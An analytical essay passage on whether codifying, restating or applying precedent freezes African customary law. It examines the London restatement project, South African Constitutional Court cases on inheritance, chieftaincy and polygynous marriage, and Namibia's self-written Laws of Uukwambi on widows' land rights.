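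Cotran gave panel members real or hypothetical disputes and asked how they would decide them, rather than asking them to recite all the rules on a topic. This was probably the project's best idea. If someone had asked the South Nyanza law panel about a wife who had been gone for three years, its members might well have mentioned the husband's duty to go after her, which is missing from their minutes.

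Hypothetical cases bring out the considerations behind a decision only if the questioner thinks of the right facts. A panel asked about a wife who leaves after nine years might say nothing about drought unless the example mentions dead cattle. Some of what the panel says will also be lost when the drafter turns the answers into a text. Allott wanted the restatements to state legal rules without explaining their social setting. He thought courts did not want to consult a sociological manual, although the project did include some social background where it seemed essential.

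Starting from a prepared draft also risks losing real differences between local customs. Cotran reported that the drafts had greatly reduced "superfluous local variations" in the recording of criminal offences. Some of these variations may have been slips of memory or different words for the same rule, but others may have been real differences that a panel gave up because the draft already had a heading for something else. Cotran maintained that he made no attempt to unify the civil law.

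Anthropologists wanted the project to study actual disputes in depth. The lawyers agreed that this was a better way to learn custom but said it was impossible on the scale they needed. Covering more than 200 tribes in one country would have taken one person several hundred years. Simon Roberts tried both approaches. He wrote the project's volume on Tswana family law, published in 1972, and in 1981 he and Comaroff published a study of how the Tswana argue about norms. A judge could find an answer much faster in the first book but would learn less from it about how the Tswana reach one.

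### A guide that judges come to depend on

Allott and Cotran answered their critics in a 1971 paper. They argued that customs varied less than they appeared, and that a restatement would freeze custom only if courts used it as a code. It was supposed to be a guide, with provision for regular revision. Allott described judges who turned to the restatements constantly but were still willing to hear expert evidence against them, or to rule that social circumstances had changed.

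Ubink answers that judges who need such a guide are badly placed to see that it is out of date. Even a diligent judge who wants to follow current practice may come from another part of the country, hear two witnesses contradict each other and reasonably decide that the book is more reliable than either.

Her evidence that this happened in Kenya is Shadle's remark that the restatement of civil law became a code in practice. He makes it near the end of an article covering 1930 to 1960, a period before Cotran's volumes appeared. Shadle knows the Kenyan courts well, but testing his claim would require knowing how often judges departed from the restatement and what evidence persuaded them. Allott's description has the same weakness, because he does not say how many judges behaved as he hoped. Tuori reports that courts used the restatements, which is compatible with either view.

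Regular revision was the stronger part of the defence because it would not have required a litigant to find witnesses. But the project did not last long enough for revision to become routine. It published volumes on Kenya, Malawi, Botswana and Ghana between 1968 and 1973, and its work ended in 1977. A restatement can remain available to judges for decades after the people responsible for updating it have left.

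### Why governments lost interest

Tuori finds growing confidence in the project's papers from the 1960s and a gradual retreat in the 1970s. At one point eleven writers were working on separate volumes, but local partners were already losing interest. In 1972 F. M. Ssekandi, who ran the Law Development Centre in Kampala, asked for help with a Ugandan restatement, but his government opposed it and nothing came of the plan. According to Cotran, people in Uganda had thought it unwise to record customary law because doing so would "tend to freeze it and hinder its eventual disappearance". Like the critics, they expected that writing custom down would freeze it, but they objected because they wanted it to die out.

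Tuori attributes the project's decline mainly to politics. New African governments wanted development and national unity, and many associated customary law with the chiefs through whom Britain had ruled. Tribal rules compiled in London were of little use to them. The project's failure is therefore poor evidence that restatements distort custom, since governments might have rejected even an accurate one for the same reasons.

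Tuori thinks the project rested on the mistaken assumption that recording could be neutral. Allott defended the project in 1987 by arguing that customary law was already part of African legal systems, and that courts could not administer it justly without understanding it fully. He had a point, because a judge with a case to decide will rely on some account of custom. Without a restatement, that account may come from an old judgment or whichever witness is available.

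A smaller project in Ethiopia went wrong in a different way. The country had adopted a civil code in 1960, drafted by the French jurist René David to transform society, and people outside the cities largely ignored it. A. Arthur Schiller, a law professor at Columbia University, hoped to show that the country could modernise by building on its own traditions. Since the nineteenth century, Tigrinya-speaking communities in the north had been writing down their customs in texts called *fethas*. Schiller set out to publish English translations and looked for the oldest and most authentic versions, but their language was so old that modern speakers could hardly understand it.

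Tuori expects that local people still cited the *fethas* as the source of their law but had long since moved away from its original meaning. If so, their norms could change without anyone amending the text, because the people who cited it also decided what it meant. Judges working from Schiller's translation would have had the old wording without the newer interpretations. Schiller never finished the project, and the revolution of 1974–75 ended any chance of completing it.

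### Precedent in Ghana and Nigeria

A precedent has one clear advantage over a restatement, because it comes from a real dispute. The judgment normally records some of the facts, so a later judge can decide that a new case is different. But the law of evidence encourages judges to turn the answer in a single case into a general rule.

Nigeria's Evidence Ordinance, which Kiye quotes from the 1958 edition of the country's laws, lets a court accept a custom without proof if another court of equal or higher rank in the same area has acted on it. The earlier court must have done so to an extent that justifies assuming that the people concerned regard the custom as binding. The ordinance does not say how many decisions this takes, so courts could settle a custom on one or two cases, and Woodman found that they did. Nigerian courts also sometimes followed decisions from Ghana, although the words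 "in the same area" should have stopped them.

A party may still bring evidence that people no longer follow a custom the courts have recognised, but Ubink reports that most judges prefer to rely on earlier decisions. The Ghanaian judge who equated customary law with what was in the courts considered himself bound by case law even when he knew that local practice differed, so better evidence would have made no difference to him. One conversation cannot show how common this attitude is, but it fits Woodman's view that courts produce a customary law of their own.

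Courts in both countries have nevertheless recognised some large changes. Verhelst gives the example of private land ownership, which Ghanaian and Nigerian judges came to accept although custom had treated land as belonging to families or communities. This change probably reached the courts because a buyer who has paid for a plot has a document, a clear interest and often the money to hire a lawyer. A widow whose neighbours have started letting widows keep the house may have none of these, and only her neighbours to support her claim.

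Precedent also applies to fewer disputes than one might think from reading law reports. In the 1960s, lawyers could not appear in most of the customary courts of Nigeria's Western Region. These courts often did not record their judgments, and few cases went to appeal, so much of what they decided never became precedent. This left local practice freer to change, but the higher courts saw little of the change. Ubink adds that many African countries publish too few decisions for judges to know what other courts have held.

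Ghana tried to give chiefs a role in developing the law. Under its Chieftaincy Act of 1961, a joint committee of chiefs could propose that a customary rule become part of the country's general law, and the minister could then enact it. The rule would override other communities' custom that had not been made part of the general law. The legal scholar William Harvey, whom Verhelst quotes, thought a rule from a rival people might be even less welcome than an English one. Tanzania's excluded groups had faced the same problem.

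### What it takes to change the record

Suppose families in the district of the hypothetical bridewealth dispute now return only half the cattle when a marriage ends after children are born. The wife's father has witnesses to a dozen such settlements, but the written rule still requires him to return all eight cattle. His chances of keeping four depend on whether that rule is in a code, a restatement or a precedent.

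| | Code, as in Tanzania | Restatement, as in Kenya | Precedent, as in Ghana and Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the judge bound? | Yes, unless a higher law overrides the code | Not formally, but courts may treat the text as a code | Usually, though a court may hear that the custom has changed |
| Who can revise the rule? | A minister on a council's proposal, or Parliament | Whoever is willing to produce a new edition | A later court, if someone brings a suitable case |
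| Who bears most of the cost? | Public bodies, and the people who press them to act | The project's funders, or a litigant who disputes the text | The litigant |
| Can the father win by proving the new practice? | Not by that alone | Yes, if the judge trusts his witnesses more than the text | Yes, if the judge is willing to depart from earlier cases |

In principle, a restatement gives the father his best chance, because a judge can accept his evidence without overruling anybody. If the restatement has effectively become a code, he is little better off than in Tanzania. Precedent is slightly less favourable to him at the start, but if he wins, the next father can cite his case. Proving his dozen settlements may cost more than the eight cattle are worth, so he could well pay instead. A rule can therefore stay out of date for years even though the courts are formally open to evidence against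 it.

Amending a code would spare each father that expense, and a government can also use amendments to give women rights that custom denies them. But Tanzania's orders show that the power to amend a code does little good when those who hold it have little reason to use it. A fixed date for reviewing the rules might help, particularly if the reviewers had to hear from widows and younger people. In the meantime, the father's witnesses matter only if the judge thinks that what families do now is relevant to what customary law is.

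## Can courts apply living customary law directly?

South African judges must consider what people do now when they apply customary law. The 1996 constitution requires them to apply customary law where it governs a dispute, and the Constitutional Court, the country's highest court, has read this as protecting living customary law. The constitution also makes customary law subject to a bill of rights and calls on courts to develop norms that conflict with it. A judge therefore has to find out what a community's law is before checking it against rights such as equality. It is easy to confuse finding a norm with changing one.

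### Inheritance by the textbook

*Mthembu v Letsela* is an example of the approach the Constitutional Court later rejected. A man died without a will in August 1993, leaving a young daughter. His father claimed the estate under male primogeniture, which passes property to the eldest son or, if there is none, to the closest man in the male line. He also tried to evict the child and her mother from their home. The child and her mother lived in a town, and Osman notes that the grandfather was not supporting them.

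The judges worked from established legal accounts of custom and did not investigate what families like this one did. The Supreme Court of Appeal ruled for the grandfather in 2000, mainly because his right to the estate had arisen before South Africa's interim constitution took effect in April 1994. It added that many black people "even to this day" would want their estates to pass this way. Even if true, that is poor evidence of what the dead man's own community regarded as binding. A minister could also divide an estate differently if custom would produce an unfair result. According to Osman, ministers rarely used this power, and none did so for this child.

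Some judges were already considering what people did in practice. In *Mabena v Letsoalo* (1998), a High Court accepted that a mother could negotiate her daughter's bridewealth, although the textbooks described this as a male guardian's role.

### A community's own rules about land

The Constitutional Court relied on conduct in *Alexkor v Richtersveld Community* (2003). The Richtersveld is a dry area in the north-west, where a largely Nama community had kept livestock for generations. After prospectors found diamonds there in the 1920s, the state shut the community out of part of its land, which eventually passed to Alexkor, a state-owned mining company. To get the land back, the community had to prove that it had owned it under its own law.

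Outsiders had needed the community's permission to graze animals there, and some had leased mineral rights from it. The judges inferred that the community had owned both the land and the minerals, and held that it was entitled to have them restored. They described indigenous law as "not a fixed body of formally classified and easily ascertainable rules". Ndulo (2017), in *Legal Pluralism, Customary Law and Women’s Rights*, highlights their warning that textbooks and precedents from before democracy had been influenced by the politics and administration of the time.

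Inferring a norm from what people did avoids the problem Comaroff and Roberts had when they asked the Tswana for definitions. But this case suited the method unusually well because the community was suing a company and the state, so its members had a common interest in one account of their law. When relatives sue each other, the people who know the custom best are often on opposite sides.

### Two daughters and a statute

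In *Bhe v Magistrate, Khayelitsha* (2004), the Constitutional Court of South Africa heard two inheritance disputes together. The first concerned Vuyo Mgolombane, who lived with Nontupheko Bhe in a temporary shelter in Khayelitsha, a township of Cape Town. They had two daughters. He bought the plot with a state housing subsidy but died in 2002 before he could build a house on it. A magistrate made his father the sole heir. The father lived far away in the Eastern Cape and planned to sell the property to pay for the funeral. In the second dispute, Charlotte Shibi had lost her unmarried brother's estate to a male cousin.

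The Chief Justice invited the National House of Traditional Leaders to comment, but it sent nothing. The judges had an affidavit from a researcher, Likhapha Mbatha, who said that people no longer universally observed the official rules, and a report from the Law Reform Commission, which found that widows often took over their husbands' land and that the youngest son might be replacing the eldest as heir. This was good evidence that many families had moved away from primogeniture, but it did not establish what any particular community had replaced it with.

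Deputy Chief Justice Pius Langa, writing for ten of the eleven judges, called official customary law "generally a poor reflection, if not a distortion of the true customary law". He blamed legislation, textbooks, expert writings and court decisions for recording the rules of succession in a way that left no room for change. He accepted that living customary law existed, but did not apply it because he did not have enough evidence to determine its content and test it against the bill of rights.

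The lawyers had suggested letting courts develop the custom case by case, using the exceptions that families already made. Langa saw much merit in this but thought it would be slow and would produce different answers to similar problems. He also expected magistrates to keep following *Mthembu* in the meantime. The court therefore struck down primogeniture in the inheritance of property to the extent that it excluded women and children born outside marriage. It applied the Intestate Succession Act, a general statute that had not previously covered these estates, and adjusted it so that several widows could share. The two girls inherited their father's property equally, and Shibi became her brother's heir.

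Langa left some room for custom by letting families agree on a different division, provided that officials made sure stronger relatives had not exploited weaker ones. He feared that custom would otherwise be less able to develop spontaneously. A family meeting can therefore still settle an estate, but any heir who refuses to agree can now rely on the statute.

Justice Sandile Ngcobo agreed that the old legislation was racist and that women should not be shut out, but he wanted to develop the customary rule. He saw a successor (*indlalifa*) as something like the trustee whom Diala and Kangwa described, rather than an owner. The successor has to consult the widow, support the dependants with his own money if necessary, and give up the position if the family removes him for failing in his duties. Ngcobo thought it was reasonable to give this job to the eldest child but not to reserve it for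 men. Until Parliament acted, he would have let either custom or the statute apply, depending on fairness and the interests of children and other dependants.

Ngcobo's approach would have preserved these duties. *To Develop or Not to Develop the Customary Law* presents it as a way to prevent the abolition of the rule, perhaps for good. But Ngcobo admitted nobody in the case had tried to establish the living law, and he doubted that people lived by the version in *Mthembu*. He would therefore have been reforming an official rule that might already have differed from practice. Langa also had evidence that heirs often took the property without the responsibilities, and that most of the dependants were too poor to sue them. Mgolombane's elder daughter was about eight when he died, so a rule that simply chose the eldest child would have made her responsible for the household.

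Given what the judges knew, the majority's remedy was the safer one for the girls. It protected them immediately, but the majority replaced custom instead of finding out how it had changed.

### A daughter as chief

Four years later the court had much better evidence of change, because a community had deliberately altered its custom. Fofoza Nwamitwa, the *hosi* (chief) of the Valoyi, a Tsonga-speaking community in the north of the country, died in 1968 without a son. Valoyi law did not then allow a woman to be chief, so his brother Richard succeeded him instead of his eldest daughter, Philla Shilubana.

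*The Role of Traditional Authorities in Developing Customary Laws* (Mmusinyane, 2009) reports that the Valoyi's royal leaders resolved in 1996 that Shilubana should succeed Richard. They accepted that a daughter could not have become chief in the past but reasoned that the new constitution had made women equal to men. Further meetings confirmed the choice in 1997. Richard took part in these decisions but withdrew his support in 1999. When he died in 2001, his son Sidwell claimed the chieftaincy. The provincial government had arranged to inaugurate Shilubana on 29 November 2002, but Sidwell obtained a court order to stop the ceremony, according to the Equal Rights Trust's *South African Constitutional Court Protects Customary Law's Development towards Gender Equality*.

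The High Court and the Supreme Court of Appeal both ruled for Sidwell. *Quote of the week*, on the legal blog Constitutionally Speaking, explains that, on the courts' reasoning, a Valoyi chief was born to the position, so the royal family could neither appoint a daughter nor change the custom. Both courts knew about the resolutions but treated them as an attempt to depart from Valoyi law, not as evidence that the law had changed.

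The Constitutional Court unanimously reversed them in 2008. Justice Johann van der Westhuizen held that past practice is an important factor in customary law, but only one factor. Courts must also consider what the community does now, respect its right to develop its own law, and weigh any change against the need for legal certainty and the protection of people's rights. Past practice may be enough to settle a case if nobody shows that the custom has changed. If the parties dispute whether it has changed, they should try to bring evidence of present practice.

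Van der Westhuizen could not conclude from the evidence that Valoyi custom, before it was amended, allowed Shilubana's appointment. But he held that the traditional authorities had the power to amend the custom and had done so in line with the constitution. Sidwell had hoped to become chief but had no vested right that would outweigh the change. The court also declined to apply an older test that required a custom to be long established and uniformly observed, because no recent development could pass it. This removed the requirement that had defeated Kula Mazibuko's claim to his twin's cattle in 1929.

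*Succession of women to traditional leadership* (2008) criticises Van der Westhuizen for insisting that a customary *law* of succession, as opposed to a customary rule, had to be amended before a woman could succeed. If preferring sons was only a rule that the royal family usually followed, it may have been using a discretion it already had when it chose a woman. By describing that choice as an amendment, the court may have made the earlier custom look more rigid than it was.

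The Valoyi decision was also unusual as evidence of living customary law. The judges had a formal decision by recognised authorities rather than an established practice, since no woman had yet taken office under it. The authorities had met on known dates and passed resolutions, so Shilubana could prove the change with documents. Allowing traditional authorities to amend custom also gives them power over those who disagree. The Valoyi used that power to admit a woman, but royal leaders elsewhere could use it to entrench themselves, within the limits of the bill of rights.

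### The consent of a first wife

In the next major case, the judges had no resolution to rely on. Modjadji Mayelane had married Hlengani Moyana under Tsonga custom in 1984, but they never registered the marriage. The South African Government's *Mayelane v Ngwenyama and Another (Women's Legal Centre Trust as Amicus Curiae)* (2013) recounts that after Moyana's death, Mayelane learned he had apparently taken a second wife, Mphephu Ngwenyama. South Africa's marriage statute allows a man to have several customary wives but does not specify whether the first wife must agree.

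Mayelane said that Tsonga custom required her consent. The Constitutional Court was unwilling to decide a whole community's law on so little evidence, so it asked for more after the hearing. Traditional leaders, scholars and people in polygynous marriages submitted affidavits, which did not all agree. According to the summary of the expert evidence in the Mail & Guardian's *Concourt* (2013), a husband customarily obtained his first wife's consent "or at the very least" informed her.

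All ten judges rejected the second marriage, but they disagreed about the custom. According to a synopsis by the Constitutional Court of South Africa, the majority of six found a duty to inform the first wife. Moyana had not told Mayelane, so the second marriage was invalid. The majority then developed Tsonga custom to make the first wife's consent necessary as well, because dignity and equality required it. Justice Zondo thought Mayelane's original evidence had already proved that custom required consent. Justice Jafta and two colleagues saw no need to develop the custom in this case.

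Dafel (2013), in *Mayelane v Ngwenyama and Another (Women's Legal Centre Trust as Amicus Curiae)*, points out that the parties had not asked the court to develop the custom and that the judges heard no argument on it. The criticism is serious, especially since the majority could have decided the case without developing the custom. The consent requirement applied only to marriages after 30 May 2013, so it did not affect Mayelane's own. But if the judges had not developed the custom, another first wife would have had to bring the issue to court, probably after her husband's death.

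The majority distinguished the norm it had found from the one it had added, but others soon confused the two. TimesLIVE's *Victory for first wives' club* (2013), published the day after the judgment, reported that under Tsonga customary law a first wife must be told and give her consent. It also quoted Jan Bekker, a customary law expert, as saying that the court had confirmed an "ancient truth". If consent was an ancient requirement, the majority had no reason to add it. A magistrate who reads that Tsonga law requires consent may reasonably assume that Tsonga families have always sought it.

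Official law has moved ahead of living law in households where husbands inform their wives but don't ask them. The reform is deliberate and may be good, but it leaves a gap between official and living law.

South Korea's Supreme Court made a comparable change in 2005. Its earlier judgments had held that only adult men could belong to a clan association, a body that looks after ancestral graves and may own valuable land. The court held that people's belief in this custom had weakened considerably, and that excluding women no longer fitted a legal order committed to equality. Adult descendants of both sexes therefore became members. Six of the thirteen judges would have admitted only women who wanted to join. The court applied the new rule to the women who had sued, but otherwise only to the future. Marie Seong-Hak Kim describes Korean customary law as "in flux" (*Texas International Law Journal*,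 2013). The Korean judges relied on a general change in society, rather than on one community's decision as in *Shilubana*. Their approach makes change easier to prove, but the new rule also bound clans that still held the old belief.

### Why current practice is hard to prove

Ngcobo listed three ways for a South African court to learn customary law. Under a 1988 statute, the court can accept a custom without proof if it can find out what the custom is "readily and with sufficient certainty". It can also hear expert evidence, or consult textbooks and earlier cases. Written custom is therefore still usually easier to establish than a new practice, which needs witnesses.

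A few authors may have noticed people departing from an old rule, and a party who wants to win may confirm it. The South African jurist A. J. Kerr, whom Langa quotes in *Bhe*, did not think this was enough for a court to declare a new rule for all future cases. His caution makes sense because the judgment will affect people who were not in court and whose practice may differ.

A court could accept weaker evidence if its finding applied only to the family in the case. But then the next family would have to call its own experts, and two magistrates could reach opposite conclusions about the same village. Treating the first judgment as a precedent would avoid the expense of new experts, but it would create the kind of lawyers' customary law that Woodman found in Ghana and Nigeria. South Africa's constitution gives judges a reason to consider evidence that custom has changed, but it does not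 provide funding to gather that evidence.

*Mthembu*, *Bhe*, *Shilubana* and *Mayelane* all began after somebody died, which made the courts' task harder. The person whose intentions mattered could no longer explain them. The surviving relatives stood to gain or lose property or office, so a judge could hardly treat their accounts of custom as disinterested, even if they were honest.

Chiefs are much better placed than rural women to supply evidence of living law. In a 2009 article, Aninka Claassens and Sindiso Mnisi described women who obtained land in their own names by appealing to need, custom and the constitution's promise of equality. These women were changing living law through many local negotiations, whereas a chief can give a court or a parliamentary committee a single statement of his community's custom. Officials already treat him as the community's representative. Claassens has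 argued that laws which strengthen chiefs' powers add to this advantage by helping them present their own version of custom as everyone's.

One of the laws she criticised, the Communal Land Rights Act of 2004, would have given traditional councils a large role in administering communal land. Osman cites Claassens and Mnisi's objection that the Act failed to reflect the family-based nature of land rights. The Constitutional Court struck it down in 2010 because Parliament had used the wrong procedure to pass it, so the judges did not have to decide whose account of custom was right.

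A court can reduce the chiefs' advantage by looking for evidence elsewhere, as the court in *Mayelane* did when it received affidavits from people in polygynous marriages. But few magistrates have the time or staff to do this for an ordinary estate. If a chief's letter and a textbook agree, a magistrate may see no reason to look further, even if the chief learned the rule from the textbook.

### How statutes brought in other law

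Langa had wanted Parliament to write a proper law of succession and warned against treating the court's order as permanent. But the Reform of Customary Law of Succession Act, passed in 2009, largely adopted the court's solution, and Osman calls the Act essentially a codification of *Bhe*. She examined it together with the Recognition of Customary Marriages Act of 1998 and found that both had imported a great deal of South Africa's common law, by which she means the country's mixture of Roman-Dutch and English law, including its statutes.

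This matters most for property. Under customary law, children, siblings and grandparents may be entitled to use a family's property, which its head manages for them. In a monogamous customary marriage, the law now normally treats the spouses as joint owners of a common estate. This gives a wife much more security against her husband, but leaves unclear what happens to the other relatives' entitlements. Osman expects state institutions to erode these entitlements by enforcing joint ownership. The succession Act similarly divides property among individual heirs and does not mention an heir's duty to support the family.

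Some of this change was overdue. In *Gumede v President of the Republic of South Africa* (2008), the Constitutional Court struck down provisions of the Natal and KwaZulu codes that still made the family head the owner of family property. Chief Justice Connor had written a similar rule for Natal about 130 years earlier. The marriage Act also gave wives equal legal status and set a minimum age of eighteen for both spouses. Osman supports such legislation because the state cannot wait for every community to abandon discrimination by itself, but she objects that the drafters adopted common-law solutions without working out how customary values could serve the same purpose.

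Women have not always been able to use the protection they gained. The marriage Act requires a husband who wants another wife to get a court-approved contract dividing the property. Osman reports that ten years after the Act, the Women's Legal Centre could find only three registered contracts. Mayelane's husband did not have one. By contrast, Osman cites research that found that officials who administer estates follow the statute rather than custom. A reform seems to have more effect when an official has to apply it than when it depends on a husband going to court.

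Both Acts also leave some questions to living customary law. The succession Act, for instance, recognises marriages in which one woman marries another to secure an heir, but does not set out the requirements. Researchers found little or no evidence of such practices among the estates they studied, perhaps because the practices are rare or because families deal with them without involving officials. Osman found no reported judgments on these provisions, which might mean that they work well or that few people can afford to litigate.

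### Handing over the bride

The marriage Act requires the families to negotiate a customary marriage and enter into or celebrate it "in accordance with customary law". It does not list the ceremonies, so each community can follow its own practice, but this leads to disputes about whether a couple were married. Judges have responded by building up their own list: the families take part, they negotiate bridewealth, and the bride's family hands her over to the groom's.

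Osman describes how courts can apply one community's requirement to another. In *Fanti v Boto*, a court dealt with a marriage under Xhosa custom. Another court then applied its finding in *Matlala v Dlamini*, although neither party was Xhosa. In some later judgments, the courts do not say whose customary law they are applying. The Act did not specify which ceremonies were required, but the courts began to fix them by citing one another. In *Mathaba v Minister of Home Affairs*, however, a judge asked what the two families had agreed was necessary. This approach is closer to how living customary law works, and an agreement between two families is easier to prove than the practice of an entire people.

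The Supreme Court of Appeal has since applied the list of requirements less strictly. In *Mbungela v Mkabi* (2019), a woman's relatives denied after her death that she had been married, because they had never formally handed her over. The court looked at the bridewealth negotiations and how the couple had lived, and upheld the marriage. It would not let the missing ceremony override their evident intention to marry. *Tsambo v Sengadi* (2020) concerned the widow of a well-known rapper. On the day the families agreed on bridewealth, his aunts had dressed her in wedding clothes and welcomed her into the family, but his father argued that there had been no proper handing over. The court again found a valid marriage and held that families could shorten the ceremony or do without it.

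The earlier High Court judgment in the Tsambo case had drawn opposite criticisms. Osman mentions a newspaper commentator who attacked it for departing from precedent, which strictly required the bride to be handed over. *Cherishing Customary Law* criticises the judge for reading the custom too narrowly and strictly, without considering its wider cultural background or what the ceremony means to the people who perform it.

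The appeal rulings help surviving spouses by making it harder for relatives to deny a marriage because a ceremony was missing. But they too can become rules that judges apply without asking about the community. In some families, a woman may not count as a wife until her relatives have handed her over, and both sides may have expected to do this later. A judge who assumed the ceremony was optional would then recognise a marriage that the families thought they were still negotiating. The judge could avoid this error by asking what the two families had agreed, provided the judge could find witnesses without too much at stake.

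Some traditional leaders want more of their law written down. In September 2026 the Xhosa king, Vulikhaya Sigcawu, backed a University of Fort Hare initiative to consolidate and codify customary law, according to allAfrica's *Amaxhosa King Calls On Academics to End Centuries of Sidelining Customary Law* (2026). The same report quotes leaders who want traditional courts to decide royal disputes, which now go to courts with colonial roots. A written code could spare communities the expense of proving their law in each new case, but, as with other codes, whoever writes it could shape it to serve their own interests.

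## Can a community write down its own law without freezing it?

Traditional leaders in northern Namibia have already done something like what the Xhosa king proposes. In the 1990s they wrote down a selection of their own norms, changing some in the process, and no legislature enacted the result. This kind of document is called a self-statement. In 2009 and 2010 Ubink studied one of them, the Laws of Uukwambi, to see whether people knew about it, whether village courts used it and whether it had changed what families did.

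### The 1993 workshop

The Uukwambi are one of seven closely related Owambo societies in northern Namibia, where almost half the country's people live. In May 1993, leaders of six of these societies met for a workshop on customary law. They wanted to bring parts of their laws into line with one another and to improve women's legal status, as Namibia's new constitution required. The seventh society had no representative there, but its king later accepted all their decisions. The workshop could not make law, so each society's council had to adopt the decisions and put them in its own document.

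Three of the Owambo societies had already recorded some of their laws in the 1980s. In Uukwambi, senior leaders had kept lists of rules for decades, though the lists differed and few other people saw them. The chief told Ubink that his oldest copy dated from 1956.

Namibia's traditional leaders had political reasons to write down their laws when they did. South Africa had governed Namibia through chiefs until independence in 1990. During the war before independence, chiefs had reported strangers to the colonial authorities and helped to draft men into the local army. Many people no longer respected them, and the new constitution hardly mentioned them. In 1991 a commission of inquiry recommended that Namibia keep its traditional leaders, who then had to win back public support. The government was also talking vaguely about codifying customary law, and leaders who wrote their own version first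 could hope to keep officials out of the process.

The most important change concerned widows. Under Owambo custom, a man's estate went to his matrilineal family (his relatives through his mother), not to his wife. These relatives were supposed to support a needy widow, but they often drove her and her children out of the house. A widow who stayed had to pay the traditional leaders for land she had already been living on. At the workshop, the commission's chairman, F. J. Kozonguizi, and Nashilongo Shivute of the president's department of women's affairs both raised the treatment of women. Shivute wanted the leaders to adjust traditional laws, not abolish them. The leaders agreed unanimously that nobody should evict a widow or make her pay for the land again.

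In a 1992–93 survey in Uukwambi, 95.7% of respondents disagreed that the husband's family should inherit all his property. As early as the 1970s, about 61% of people interviewed in the Owambo area thought the surviving spouse and children should inherit everything, and another 21% thought they should inherit part. A restatement of what families actually did in 1993 would have recorded a rule that few people defended. The leaders instead wrote down a norm that people wanted but did not yet follow.

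Public support had not been enough in the past. R. J. Gordon, whose research Ubink cites, found that the Owambo had argued about widows' inheritance for more than a century. Chiefs, missionaries and colonial administrators had tried to improve the position of widows, mostly without success, so the new rule might well have failed too.

### Two cows or four

The Laws of Uukwambi are short. Eleven pages cover how the leaders make law, how the courts are ranked, penalties for offences from murder to adultery, and rules on matters such as land, cattle, trees and the sale of alcohol. Thirteen "law articles" follow, most of which give only a penalty. The main provision on inheritance makes the surviving spouse the owner of the house, and another lets a widow bring a case against relatives who treat her unfairly. The only other family law is in short sections on adultery and the pregnancy of unmarried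 women. The leaders thus avoided the questions about marriage that a written rule is most likely to distort.

Villagers talked most about the fixed fines. A headman told Ubink that leaders used to adjust a fine to a person's behaviour, so that someone who seemed disrespectful might owe "four cows instead of two". Every headman and headwoman has since received a copy of the laws. The chairman or secretary of a village court usually reads out the relevant parts once the cases have been called, and people in the audience cite them during the discussion. When residents of Omaandi village complained about a fine that did not match the text, the senior headwoman ordered the headman in writing to correct it.

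Most of the leaders welcomed the change, although it took away some of their power. One headman said his job was easier because it was "no longer me who is saying this or that". Another said that people used to feel the headman had punished them personally, but cooperated more now that he could show them the rule. A few people were less impressed, saying that some headmen had never told their villages about the laws, that many villagers could not read, or that people knew the law better but respected the courts' decisions no more than before.

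A court that is not allowed to double a fixed fine for rudeness may also be unable to reduce it for a poor family. The villagers seem to have thought fixed fines were worth this drawback. They had seen some leaders misuse their discretion, and anyone at a hearing can easily check a fine set as a number of cattle.

### Who knew about the laws

Ubink spent September 2009 to February 2010 in Uukwambi. She interviewed leaders, farmers, women and officials, held group discussions, watched court meetings and ran a survey in 216 rural households. Her figures on the written laws come from 162 respondents.

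| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does Uukwambi have written customary laws? | 162 people | 40.7% yes, 10.5% no, 48.8% did not know |
| The same question, by sex | Men and women separately | 56.7% of men and 29.3% of women said yes |
| The same question, by age | People in their twenties and in their sixties | 17% and 63.3% said yes |
| What do you think of the written laws? | The 66 who knew of them | 95.5% positive or very positive |
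| Have they made court decisions fairer? | Those who knew of them | 98.4% agreed |
| Do you know that relatives may not take a widow's land? | 162 people | 81.4% knew |
| Do you know that a widow need not pay to keep it? | 162 people | 80.8% knew |
| Has this happened to a widow in your village in the last three years? | The 132 who knew that relatives may not take her land | 8% had heard of a case |

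The overwhelming approval figures cover only respondents who had heard of the laws. Men were almost twice as likely as women to know about them, and people in their sixties were almost four times as likely as people in their twenties. About two-thirds of respondents had never attended a court meeting in their village. The survey therefore cannot show what most young women would think of the laws.

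More surprisingly, twice as many respondents knew that relatives may not evict a widow as knew that Uukwambi had written laws. So at least half of those who knew the norm did not know that their leaders had written it down. It probably spread by word of mouth, through court cases, conversations with neighbours and perhaps speeches by politicians. If people also follow it, it has become living customary law, even though it began as a reform.

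### Did the text protect widows?

There is some evidence that people did follow it. In 1992–93, 58% of 63 women questioned in Uukwambi were convinced that they would inherit nothing when their husbands died. This figure can't be compared directly with the 81.4% who knew the new norm in 2009–10, because the earlier survey measured what a small group of women expected to happen, while the later one measured whether men and women knew a rule. A woman may know the rule and still expect her in-laws to ignore it.

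Reports of actual disputes are more useful. One senior headman's court heard only one case of this kind in 2009. Namibia set up Communal Land Boards in 2003, partly to settle certain land disputes. A member of one board recalled many complaints about widows' land in its first three-year term, far fewer in its second and none in its third. A member of another board said it also received none in its third term. These accounts rely on the memories of a few officials, and a widow who expects to lose may never complain. But the accounts agree with the survey, in which few people had heard of a recent case. Relatives continued to take movable property, however, especially livestock.

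Even if evictions became rare, the self-statement may not be the reason. In 2002 Namibia's parliament passed the Communal Land Reform Act, which gives the surviving spouse the right to the land and bans any payment for it. Complaints to the land boards fell after this Act rather than straight after the 1993 workshop, which suggests that the statute caused much of the decline. But the boards did not exist before 2003, so we cannot tell from their experience whether evictions had already become less common in the 1990s.

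Two other findings point to the self-statement. Of the people who knew the norm, 64.4% attributed it to customary law and only 21.2% to statute. Many also told Ubink that when both parents die, the child who takes over must still pay the headman. The 2002 Act abolished that payment as well, but the Laws of Uukwambi did not, so people's beliefs matched the community's own document rather than the Act. This is good evidence of which rule people had learned, but weaker evidence of why in-laws obeyed it. A dead man's brother might have called the norm customary but left the widow alone because he feared the land board.

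Statutes alone have done poorly elsewhere. Ghana passed a law in 1985 that gave widows and children the house a man had acquired himself and most of his other property. A 1998 study in four areas found that people generally knew the law existed but seldom applied it, and that widows were only slightly better off. Ubink reports similarly weak results from Malawi, Zimbabwe, Zambia, Liberia and Rwanda. Many widows there did not know their rights or could not reach a state court, and traditional courts often did not know the statute or would not apply it. In Uukwambi, by contrast, a widow could get much the same answer from her headman as from the state. The countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is rough, but the leaders' support probably mattered.

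### Weak leaders and cheap land

Ubink doubts that other communities could simply copy Uukwambi. It helped that the leaders wrote little and concentrated on fines. Most cases in their courts concerned public order and few concerned marriage or divorce, so a short list of penalties covered much of the courts' work.

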